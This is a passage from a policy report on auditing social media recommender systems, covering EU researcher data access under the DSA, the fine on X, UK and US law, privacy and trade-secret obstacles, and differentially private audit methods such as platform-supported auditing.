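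An official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which is a strong reason to doubt that auditors should always start with the code. The legal question was whether TikTok had adequately assessed and reduced a risk, and the investigators could answer it by observing the feed and reading the company's records of what it knew. The European Commission had relied on similar material in February, when it criticised features such as endless scrolling. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design* cites TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information.

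Deciding what TikTok should do instead is harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission's suggestions include no longer using viewing time to choose videos and relying more on what users explicitly ask for. Viewing time is a sensible target because it strongly shaped the feeds of Mosnar's bots. But removing it could make the feed worse for people with harmless interests who rarely press any buttons. TikTok could measure this with an A/B test, and the Commission can demand the results of any test TikTok has already run.

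Inside access would also help settle the dispute over the facts. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresent the platform's architecture. Outsiders can't judge this yet, because the investigators are keeping their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

### Vetted researchers are still waiting

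The route to non-public data for vetted researchers opened on 28 October 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises the seven conditions for using it. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, need the data they ask for, study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and publish the results free of charge.

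In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application that they and a colleague submitted on the first day. They wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok might have affected the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's data interface, and for non-public material such as users' reports of posts, reshares outside the platform and internal enforcement guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, for failing five of the seven conditions.

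Some of the failures were formal. All three team members worked full time at Dutch universities, but the team had not proved its status as researchers because its documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. Other objections concerned security, commercial independence, the publication plan, and whether the team needed all the data for the periods it requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly accept the decision. They had prepared the request like a grant application, and now think researchers should treat it as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. That is good advice, but it will favour large universities.

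By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official saying that nobody had yet obtained access. At a conference in Hamburg on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had still not approved any applications (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

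More than ten months after the route opened, it had produced no data. Part of the delay is defensible, because the data can include what individual people watched, and a leak would be very harmful. The process was also new to the regulators. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before much of the official guidance existed, and Ireland's regulator handles most of the large platforms with limited staff. But the feed keeps changing and operators may delete old logs, so each month of delay reduces a team's chance of finding out what people saw before, for example, an election in 2024.

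Researchers also have to request data without knowing what a company holds. The DSA's rules require platforms to publish data catalogues, but Weller called these underdeveloped and very superficial. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies worry about "fishing expeditions", while researchers answer that overly precise requests could keep them from finding risks nobody has thought of yet. The companies' concern about vague requests is reasonable, but they could fix much of the problem by publishing better catalogues.

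After approval, Ireland's regulator sends the company a formal request, and the company can ask for changes or mediation before it hands anything over, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A researcher who wants to compare TikTok with Instagram has to make two applications.

### The fine on X

Researchers have got further with public data, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(12), they can request this data from the company directly, without going through a regulator. Although this access is not privileged, auditors can use public posts to check what a company tells them.

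The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing access to public data, and the rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its records of advertisements. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) draws on the text of the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published in January 2026. For the first five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Only three employees worked on the applications, all part-time.

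X also rejected researchers from outside the EU, although the law requires only that their work help people understand risks within the EU. Its terms of service banned researchers from scraping public posts, which the Commission found to be "in direct contradiction" with the DSA. X's argument that the data were too sensitive to share was weak, because the company sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

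In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. Eligible researchers will get free access to data and faster decisions on their requests, and X's terms will no longer forbid them to scrape. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit of the changes. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission clarified several points before accepting the plan.

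X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, and that the Commission said it would defend the decision. Some researchers have also won a legal fight for access to X's data under the DSA, according to a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. Peers writes, however, that EU case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can generally enforce the DSA in court.

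The Commission also made preliminary findings against TikTok over public data in October 2025 and accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress. Bruns noted in March 2026 that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

Even when platforms approve most applications, researchers can get incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri ran sock puppets during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the platforms sent them, and then looked for the same posts in the official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts that the bots had seen, only because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Posts often became unavailable because they had broken the rules, and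 a researcher studying harmful content would particularly want to see these.

The tools also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's website sent 186 data fields to the user's browser, and its research tool provided 32 of them. Many of the missing fields showed how the platform had treated the post, including moderation labels and signs that TikTok had demoted it. Without these fields, a researcher can study what people post and watch but learns little about what the recommender did.

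X has promised to supply "appropriate volumes" of data, but nobody has defined "appropriate", so the data could have similar gaps. Bekavac and Palmieri therefore want X's auditor to compare what the research tool provides with what users see. This is a sensible test, because if the auditor only checks that X has an application form and answers applications on time, X could pass while leaving out half the posts.

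### The United Kingdom and the United States

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information, interview staff, enter premises and watch remotely while a company demonstrates or tests its algorithms. It can also order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom may appoint and the company must pay. The drawback is that the Act does not require yearly independent audits, as the DSA does, so an expert examines a company only when Ofcom orders a report.

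Britain's plans for researcher access are less detailed than the EU's rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to give information to independent researchers. In July 2025 Ofcom set out three options: clarify the existing law, create new duties enforced by a regulator, or have an independent intermediary manage access. Until ministers make such regulations, the act does not entitle researchers to any data. Meanwhile, British researchers can apply for data under the DSA, but only to study risks in the EU.

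The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have required platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, but neither version passed. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of anything. In December 2020 it sent such orders to nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Its staff published their report in September 2024, by which time many of the systems the companies had described had probably changed.

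American courts have done more than regulators to make internal documents public, through cases like those against Meta and TikTok. An auditor's access after such a case depends on the settlement. Meta's agreement with the states provides for an auditor with wide access. TikTok's agreement with Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommender as the Commission's case, according to a Commission official quoted by Martin.

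In August 2026, senators demanded answers from TikTok about an internal review that Bloomberg had reported. According to Martin, the review showed that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

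The control group raises an ethical problem, but if TikTok chose it at random, it may provide the best evidence on whether the safeguards work. The Commission could demand the results under the DSA if it needed them to check compliance. TikTok does not have to answer a request from individual senators, though a congressional committee could issue a subpoena.

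## Legal and commercial obstacles to access

Operators that refuse auditors access usually cite user privacy first, and the concern is often justified. A teenager's viewing history may suggest an eating disorder, or a sexual orientation that the teenager has told nobody about. Once outsiders have a copy, the operator can't take it back. Operators also cite trade secrets, free speech and the risk of helping spammers, but they tend to say less about their concerns over lawsuits, cost and competitors.

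### How Cambridge Analytica made companies cautious

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a personality quiz that around 270,000 people installed as a Facebook app. Facebook then let apps gather information about users' friends, so the quiz yielded data on as many as 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in 2015, told those involved to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. Newspaper reports in March 2018 caused a scandal, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion.

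Since then, platforms' lawyers have had a ready example of what can happen when an academic gets hold of user data. But the affair is a poor guide to audits, because Kogan used a channel open to any app developer, no regulator had approved the project, and the data left Facebook's computers. An auditor who works on the operator's machines and takes away only totals couldn't repeat what Kogan did, but might still be able to look up a neighbour's data.

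The affair may also have given Facebook an excuse to shut out researchers. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded the political ads that volunteers saw. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under the FTC settlement, but the FTC replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. After a $5 billion fine, the company's lawyers had reason to read the settlement cautiously, but the project had also embarrassed Facebook by finding political ads that it had failed to label.

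### What European privacy law allows

Under the GDPR, anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases. The basis an operator can rely on depends mostly on whether the law requires it to share the data.

Under the European Commission's regulation on researcher access, a data request approved by a regulator under the Digital Services Act creates a legal obligation for the operator. Legal obligation is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. The request also covers the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health and political opinions. An operator therefore can't refuse on the grounds that the GDPR forbids all sharing, though it can argue about safeguards. The researchers need their own legal basis and have to show that they have assessed the risks.

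The DSA and the GDPR apply side by side. Wünschelbaum's *Without Prejudice to What?* explains that the EU's newer digital laws all state that they apply "without prejudice" to the GDPR. A later and more specific law would normally override an earlier one where they conflict, but because of this clause, a researcher who has a right to data under the DSA must still limit the request to what the study needs.

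It is hard to say how much data a study needs, and there is no official guidance. On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). They cover recommender systems but not researchers' access. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) acknowledged that people had noticed this gap and promised to address the subject separately. Until it does, a university that wants a million viewing histories can only guess whether privacy authorities would accept that number.

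The September guidelines affect auditors indirectly. According to the EDPB, an operator that identifies a systemic risk will probably have to write a data protection impact assessment, which is another document an auditor can ask for. The board also says that an operator should stop collecting data to profile users while they have the non-profiling feed switched on. This is good for those users, but it could leave an auditor who wants to compare the two feeds with less data on the non-profiling one. The auditor should find out before the study starts what data the operator keeps for other lawful purposes.

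Voluntary access is legally harder. Without an order, an operator would probably rely on "legitimate interests", for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November, set three conditions. Suppose TikTok wanted to let a university count how many users have feeds dominated by sad videos. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, as a check for harm to users presumably is. Second, the data must be necessary, so TikTok could not hand over individual histories if totals for groups of 1,000 users would answer the question just as well. Third, users' own interests must not outweigh the purpose. Whether they do depends partly on what users would expect and how well the university protects them.

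Even then, TikTok would need a further exception if the histories revealed users' health, as a feed full of depression videos might. The EDPB's April draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), says that national or EU law can provide one, and that researchers can otherwise ask for explicit consent. Consent would bring back the volunteer bias that inside access was supposed to remove. So a company that wants to cooperate may be safer waiting for a regulator's order, even though the law encourages research.

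In other ways the draft favours researchers. It presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the company's original purpose in collecting them, and it lets companies give research "significant weight" against users' interests. These advantages apply only to genuine science. A university study would usually qualify, but an accounting firm that checks compliance might not, in which case it would have to rely on the DSA's separate rules for paid auditors.

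Anonymous data would avoid most of these problems, since the GDPR doesn't apply to them, but detailed logs are hard to anonymise. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's owner, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines, and in 2026 the Commission proposed measures to anonymise the people who typed the searches. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, warned the Commission that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. Searches and clicks can also contain personal data about people other than the searcher, and the GDPR still applies to those data.

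### Trade secrets

When a national regulator, such as Ireland's, sends an operator a data request, the DSA gives the operator 15 days to ask for changes. The operator must argue either that it doesn't have the data or that access would create "significant vulnerabilities" for the security of its service or for confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

The European Commission's regulation limits the second ground by requiring the regulator to consider whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already reduce it. Commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researchers get access, for example by making them work in a secure environment that logs what they do, but not automatically a reason to refuse access.

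An operator can still gain a lot of time. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. The company then has 15 days to object and the regulator 15 days to respond. If the company dislikes the answer, it has five working days to propose mediation, the two sides have 20 to begin it, and it can last for 40:

16 weeks + about 4 weeks + 13 weeks ≈ 33 weeks

The regulator can shorten this by declining to mediate, and if mediation fails, its decision stands. But it can extend the first deadline, and the company can go to court at any point. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* adds that regulators and researchers have little opportunity to verify an objection, because only the company knows its systems. The regulator may consult independent experts, which should help if it can find people who have worked on a large recommender.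 It also has to publish a summary of each request and of any changes, so researchers will eventually be able to see which objections worked.

A competitor would probably not learn very much from a recommender's code alone. X has published most of its recommender, and a rival that copied the files would still lack the users whose clicks train the models. An archive of A/B tests is more valuable. If a company has tried 5,000 changes and kept 500, a rival with the archive could copy those 500 without testing the other 4,500. Unfortunately for auditors, this archive is also among the best evidence on what a recommender does to people and which safer versions the company rejected.

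A company that shows such an archive to one auditor under a non-disclosure agreement still has a trade secret, whereas publishing the archive would end it. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A non-disclosure agreement is such a step. Companies already risk disclosure by thousands of employees, some of whom leave for competitors. One more person who has signed an agreement adds little to that risk, especially if the auditor must observe a cooling-off period before working for a rival.

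*The Soap Box as a Black Box* (Leerssen, 2020) argues that confidential access reserved for trusted regulators or researchers scales badly, excludes many people and can compromise independence, and recommends supplementing it with public data. Companies can also stretch confidentiality too far. For example, TikTok's definition of "easily accessible" was blacked out in its audit report, though it seems unlikely to have commercial value to a competitor.

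### Would disclosure help spammers?

X gave security as its reason for withholding the ranking weights in January 2026. The fear is that people who know how posts are ranked will write to rank well instead of to satisfy their readers. This does happen. Bekavac and Mayer found that most commentary on X's 2025 code consisted of informal posts that tried to "reverse engineer" the system or help post authors reach more people. If copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like, authors will ask readers to copy the link, and a copied link becomes a less reliable sign that someone wanted to share the post. X left the weight for copied links at 20 from August to December 2026, which is weak evidence that the abuse was tolerable.

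Secrecy protects some rules better than others. Suppose a filter blocks any account that posts more than a certain number of links a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. A spammer who doesn't know the limit can create an account, post 500 links and see whether the filter reacts. If it does, the next account posts 250, and if not, 750. Each test halves the range, so ten accounts are enough:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

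Hiding this limit hardly slows a determined spammer, who can find it by testing with cheap accounts. An operator can make the limit harder to find by reacting late or at random. A trained model that weighs hundreds of signals is much harder to work out by testing, and publishing it would let spammers practise on a copy without losing accounts.

Commercial spammers can run such tests all day, whereas a university ethics board may object to ten fake accounts posting thousands of links. Secrecy can therefore hide a rule from honest researchers for longer than from the people it is supposed to stop. But a platform can have its spam filter audited without publishing it. The auditor could report, for example, that the filter wrongly blocks 3% of posts by charities without revealing how it recognises spam. The European Commission similarly kept secret its methods for testing TikTok's feed.

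| Material | Main risk if the operator publishes it | Main risk if it shows a bound auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Authors write posts to suit them | A leak |
| Spam filter | Spammers practise on a copy | A leak, with serious results |
| Archive of A/B tests | Rivals skip years of work | The auditor later joins a rival |
| Viewing histories | Anyone can look up individuals, and publication is usually illegal | The auditor looks up individuals |

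### What counts as "data"

An operator can also accept that it must share data but dispute what counts as data, a term the DSA does not define. Annabell studied how companies define it, and the media scholar Fabio Giglietto's online research notes summarize the main findings. The study used ten submissions to a public consultation in late 2024, which covered 15 of the 25 services then on the EU's list, and the data catalogues that companies published from November 2025.

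The companies disagreed about what they should have to share. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that it should not have to create new data, for instance by building software to record something it had never recorded, and questioned whether researchers were competent enough. The companies' catalogues also differed. Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and interfaces, while TikTok, Amazon and the shopping platform Temu listed mostly numerical measures. Zalando's catalogue was the broadest and included A/B tests and documents on content moderation, so companies can evidently describe such material without serious harm.

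Meta's objection to producing new data is reasonable up to a point. The Commission's regulation accepts that a company can't share what doesn't exist, and building a new logging system for every researcher would be expensive. But some new data takes only a query to produce. If TikTok stores what each user watched, it can use those records to count the users whose feeds were mostly sad videos. If it discards the videos that its ranking rejected, recording them in future would require new software. It seems reasonable to require the query and negotiate over the software. This risks encouraging companies to stop keeping records they would rather not share. The Commission can order a company to retain documents during an investigation, but researchers have no such power.

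According to Tech Policy Press, it is also unclear whether researchers can ask for inferred data, such as a label that marks a user as interested in dieting, or for internal policy documents. Inferred data should probably count, because the European Commission's examples include "data used to personalise recommendations", which describes a recommender's guesses about a user. Policy documents are a harder case, because the Commission's closest example is changelogs for moderation systems.

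*Seeing in the dark* argues for a broad reading that includes data about the whole system, because researchers cannot precisely request what they don't know exists. This argument is persuasive for a first, exploratory look, perhaps at a small sample, but less so for a million people's histories, because privacy law requires a reason for each kind of data.

Similar disputes arise over public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes companies that rejected researchers because their projects did not *exclusively* concern systemic risks in the EU. Hardly any study would pass that test, since a finding about how TikTok's feed affects German teenagers is also evidence about teenagers elsewhere.

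### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, but it allows some forced disclosure. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Much of the dispute over transparency laws is about whether they meet these conditions.

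A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that requiring these reports would probably violate the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on contentious subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law. The month before the X ruling, in a case brought by the industry group NetChoice, the same court had upheld an order blocking another California law's requirement that companies report on how their products might harm children. That requirement is fairly similar to the risk assessments central to the DSA, so a direct copy of the DSA could well fail in American courts.

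In *Moody v. NetChoice*, its main ruling on feeds, the Supreme Court in July 2024 treated a platform's choices about what to show as protected expression when they follow the platform's own content standards. The Court sent challenges to laws in Texas and Florida back to lower courts, and did not decide whether a feed is also protected if its algorithm responds only to what users do. An operator that tells a court its ranking expresses its own editorial views might therefore struggle to claim publicly that the feed merely reflects what people like.

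These laws mostly required companies to write statements for the public or the state to read. An auditor who examines logs and reports how often a filter fails does not make the company say anything, so the objection is weaker, but it still has some force. In 2019 a federal appeals court sided with The Washington Post and other newspapers against a Maryland law on online political ads, and one of the duties it blocked was keeping records for state officials to inspect. The court stressed that the plaintiffs were news publishers, and a platform would have to persuade a court that it deserves the same treatment.

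Trade secrets have separate constitutional protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that they can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. This again favours confidential inspection over publication. Congress may test these limits, as *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Meanwhile, American plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through lawsuits, since courts have long had the power to order their disclosure.

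### Demands from abroad

Some American politicians regard the DSA as a way for Europe to censor American speech. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) cites attacks on the law in Congress and X's challenge to a German court decision that would have forced it to share data with researchers. In August 2025 the chairman of the FTC warned US technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy a foreign government might break American law. The US government has also imposed visa sanctions on some civil society groups, which Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Is a Lightning Rod for Debate* lists among the threats researchers now face.

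The charge of censorship fits data access poorly, because giving researchers data doesn't remove any posts. The law also applies to non-American companies, which Peers notes make up nearly half of the EU's list, including firms from China, Canada and the EU itself. Still, trade pressure could weaken enforcement. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) found it noteworthy in *Time To Deliver* that the Commission adopted the rules on researcher access just before a deadline in its trade talks with the United States. The adoption suggests that the pressure was not decisive then.

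The DSA allows researchers to be based outside Europe, as *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes. But if they receive personal data there, the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply, and these can apply even if they only view the data on a European server through a remote connection. A team in California would need extra legal arrangements, or a partner in Europe to do the analysis.

### Why opening up seldom pays

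A company could solve most of these legal problems with a good contract and a secure room, but many would still refuse access because the auditor might find problems.

An auditor's findings can be used against the company in court. The American states built much of their case against Meta on the company's own research, and they reached an agreement worth $17 billion. A lawyer could therefore advise a company not to do such studies, so that a complaint can't cite them. Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission a sensitive review in the hope that legal privilege will keep it out of court, but this also keeps it from the public. However, avoiding audits leaves the harm in place, which may increase the eventual damages. In Europe, the DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, so they cannot avoid studying them there.

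In the United States, an airline that promptly reports and fixes its own violation can usually avoid a civil penalty. A similar rule for recommender systems is a possible solution, because it would make companies less afraid of audits. The rule would have to exclude problems that a company already knew about, or companies could leave them unreported for years and still avoid a penalty.

Engineers' time is the smaller cost. If six engineers who each cost $400,000 a year spend half their time on an audit for three months, the bill is:

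6 × 0.5 × 0.25 × $400,000 = $300,000

Large operators can easily afford this. But the few people who understand the whole system also launch new features, and their managers will notice when they are taken off that work.

Competition makes the decision harder still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of a finding that would cost the company $100 million. Half of that loss would be damages and half would be users and advertisers who leave for rivals. The expected cost of opening up is then:

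2 + 0.1 × 100 = $12 million

If the company expects the audit to bring a reputational benefit worth $5 million, it will refuse. If a law forces its rivals to admit auditors too, and they have the same flaw, users have nowhere better to go, so the expected cost falls to 2 + 0.1 × 50 = $7 million. The company still won't want the audit, but most of its disadvantage compared with its rivals is gone. Meta seems to think this way, at least about safety measures, since part of its settlement depends on whether competitors accept similar terms.

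Economists argue that voluntary disclosure should spread by itself. If customers assume that a silent company has something to hide, the best company will disclose to prove them wrong. The second best then looks suspicious and follows, and so on. This hasn't happened with recommenders, probably because so few companies let auditors in that refusing carries no stigma. A company also can't be sure what an auditor would find, so even one with a fairly good feed has a reason to refuse.

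### Tools that companies took back

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Klinger describes how research on platforms long relied on data interfaces that companies opened "voluntarily and temporarily". Twitter was among the most generous. From January 2021, academics could search its full archive and download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in early 2023 it withdrew the free interface. Musk said that scammers and manipulators were abusing it. That was presumably true of free access in general, but the company could have kept the academic version, which required an application. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reports that free research access to X now exists only in the cases that the DSA specifies, and that everyone else has to pay.

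In the same months, Twitter published its recommender code. A company can disclose how its system works in general while restricting access to records that might embarrass it.

Sharing data can bring a company bad publicity, as it did for Facebook with CrowdTangle. Facebook bought this tool in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it to see which public posts got the most reactions. In 2020 a New York Times reporter, Kevin Roose, began to publish a daily list of the ten best-performing links, in which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook objected that reactions don't measure how many people see a post. This was correct, but Facebook didn't share its data on views. In early 2021 it prepared a report on its most viewed content, but shelved it after finding that the top link was a story suggesting that a Covid vaccine might have killed a doctor. It released the report that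 August, after the Times had obtained a copy.

Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and, after renaming itself Meta, closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, but users have to apply and most news organizations don't qualify. YouTube and TikTok had never offered anything as open as CrowdTangle, so reporters couldn't publish a similarly embarrassing daily list about them.

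Legal rights are harder to withdraw, though companies can still act as gatekeepers. *Post-Post-API Age* warns that platforms screen applicants even for public data under the DSA, which recreates the "independence by permission" that Wagner saw at Meta. It therefore helps to have several routes to the data, so that researchers keep some access if an operator closes one. Boutopoulou reports that a British taskforce recommends developing scraping, data donation and an independent intermediary side by side, with legal protection for people who scrape in the public interest.

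### What a company can gain

Some companies give outsiders access without being ordered to, partly because they benefit from it. An outsider may find a fault before the press does, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring software. Access can also cost the company little. In 2021, after the controversy over how its software cropped a photo of Barack Obama, Twitter released the model behind that software and invited anyone to look for bias, with a first prize of $3,500. The winner showed that the model was biased toward faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Twitter got useful research and good publicity, although it risked little because it had largely stopped using the software.

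A company that badly needs credibility has more to gain from an audit it cannot suppress. Meta's 2020 election studies gave it results that few people would have believed from its own staff, but to get them it had to accept that it could not block publication. An audit that a company can suppress is much less useful to it, because critics will assume that it published only the favorable results.

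Gentler treatment by regulators is the largest potential reward for granting inside access, but also the least certain. TikTok reportedly spent about $1.5 billion on its plan to reassure American officials, which included letting Oracle inspect its code. Congress still passed a law in April 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. Many lawmakers were worried about who owned the app, which a code review could not change. An operator that hopes for leniency should ask the regulator to say in writing what it would accept as proof before opening its systems.

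## Limited access, privacy protection and proof of what runs

Auditors can answer many questions without being given viewing histories or trade secrets. For example, an auditor checking whether a platform's ranking favours men over equally qualified women in showing a job ad needs only two sets of scores, not the ranking code or the users' histories.

### Scoring a test audience

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) propose a procedure for this, called platform-supported auditing, in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*. The auditor chooses a piece of content, such as an ad for an engineering job, and recruits volunteers who state their gender and qualifications. The auditor then uploads the ad with two lists of accounts, one of qualified men and one of qualified women. The platform's ranking model scores the ad's relevance to each person under the same conditions, such as time of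 day. The platform counts how many people on each list got each score, adds random noise to the counts and sends them to the auditor, who checks whether the two groups differ.

Outsiders who study job ads usually buy real ads and count who sees them. They can't easily separate the effect of the ranking from other causes, such as rival advertisers outbidding them for women's attention or men spending more time online that day. Scoring a fixed list of volunteers avoids both problems. Platforms wouldn't have to build much, since they already let advertisers upload customer lists. Those tools fail to match some people to their accounts, which caused errors in earlier work, so Imana and colleagues suggest uploading account names instead. The auditor also supplies the volunteers' gender, so the platform wouldn't have to start collecting it.

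The procedure checks only the score, but what people see also depends on which candidates the system gathers, what it filters out and, for ads, how much advertisers bid. A platform could score men and women equally and still show an ad mostly to men. The procedure was also only a proposal, and no platform had agreed to try it.

### Why the platform adds noise

A relevance score can reveal private information. If a platform rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may be disabled. Totals can also reveal individual scores. An auditor could ask how many people on a list of 500 got a high score, then ask again with one person removed, and the difference would show whether that person got a high score.

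Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. Take any two datasets that are identical except that one includes an extra person. A method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S and whichever dataset comes first,

Pr(answer from one dataset is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer from the other dataset is in S)

So the answer would have been almost as likely without any given person's data. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of an answer by at most 11%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most about 2.7.

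To make a table of counts differentially private, the platform adds a random number from a Laplace distribution to each count. On average, the noise moves a count up or down by 1/ε people. If 120 women got a certain score, the auditor might see 121 at ε = 1, or 109 at ε = 0.1.

### How many more volunteers the noise requires

Imana and colleagues work out how many people an auditor needs in each group. Let α be the largest acceptable gap between the groups, δ the accepted risk of error, and k the number of groups multiplied by the number of possible scores:

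without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2k/δ)

with noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3k/δ)

With two groups, scores from 1 to 100, an acceptable gap of 20 percentage points and a 5% risk of error, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, about four times as many. The increase is at most 6.34-fold when ε is above α/2, which is 0.1 here.

The fourfold figure is probably too pessimistic for moderate privacy. The proof reserves half of the permitted error for the noise, even when the noise is tiny. If the auditor divides the error to suit the actual noise, the same method needs only about 650 people per group at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it needs about 1,850, so the published figure is close to what strong privacy requires.

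The choice of test is a bigger problem than the noise. The test in the example measures the largest difference between the groups in the share of people who get any single score. If a model spread men evenly over scores from 51 to 100 and women evenly over scores from 1 to 50, each score would have 2% of one group and none of the other. The largest gap would be 2 percentage points, so the model would pass a test with a 20-point threshold despite scoring every man above every woman. The auditor should instead compare the shares of each group that score above a given level. For scores above 50, that gap would be 100 percentage points. Imana and colleagues mention this version for continuous scores, but it also makes sense for a 100-point scale. It requires adding many noisy counts, but at ε = 1 the total noise in 50 counts is typically about ten people, which hardly matters in a group of 1,879.

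To test for a gap of 5 points instead of 20, the auditor needs 16 times as many people, or about 7,200 per group without noise and 30,000 with it. Earlier outside audits had several thousand participants, so the platform would probably have to help recruit people.

Each further answer also weakens privacy protection. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to at most ε = 1, so companies limit the total with a privacy budget and stop answering when an analyst has used it up. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes software that LinkedIn built to enforce such a budget for its marketing customers. A company that already does this for advertisers can't easily claim that doing it for auditors would be too difficult.

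Noisy totals can still be useful to an auditor. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of how differently two models treated racial groups. One model predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend, and the other predicted who had public health insurance. With more than 5,000 people in the data, noisy totals gave reliable results even at ε = 0.05. With 1,000 people, the auditor needed weaker privacy protection, with ε at about 0.5.

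Individual records misled the auditor more easily when the company shared only some of the rows or columns. In the prisoner model, the true gap disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000 records, more than a tenth of the simulated audits found a gap in the opposite direction, and with 500 records a quarter did. Removing one important column could also mislead an auditor who then ran the model on the incomplete records. These models were not recommenders, but an auditor offered a choice between a small extract of anonymised feeds and noisy totals for millions of users should seriously consider the totals.

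### Sending the code to the data

Platform-supported auditing is limited to one type of question. Remote analysis is more flexible because the auditor writes the code. The company runs it on its own computers and returns only the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with recommender data.

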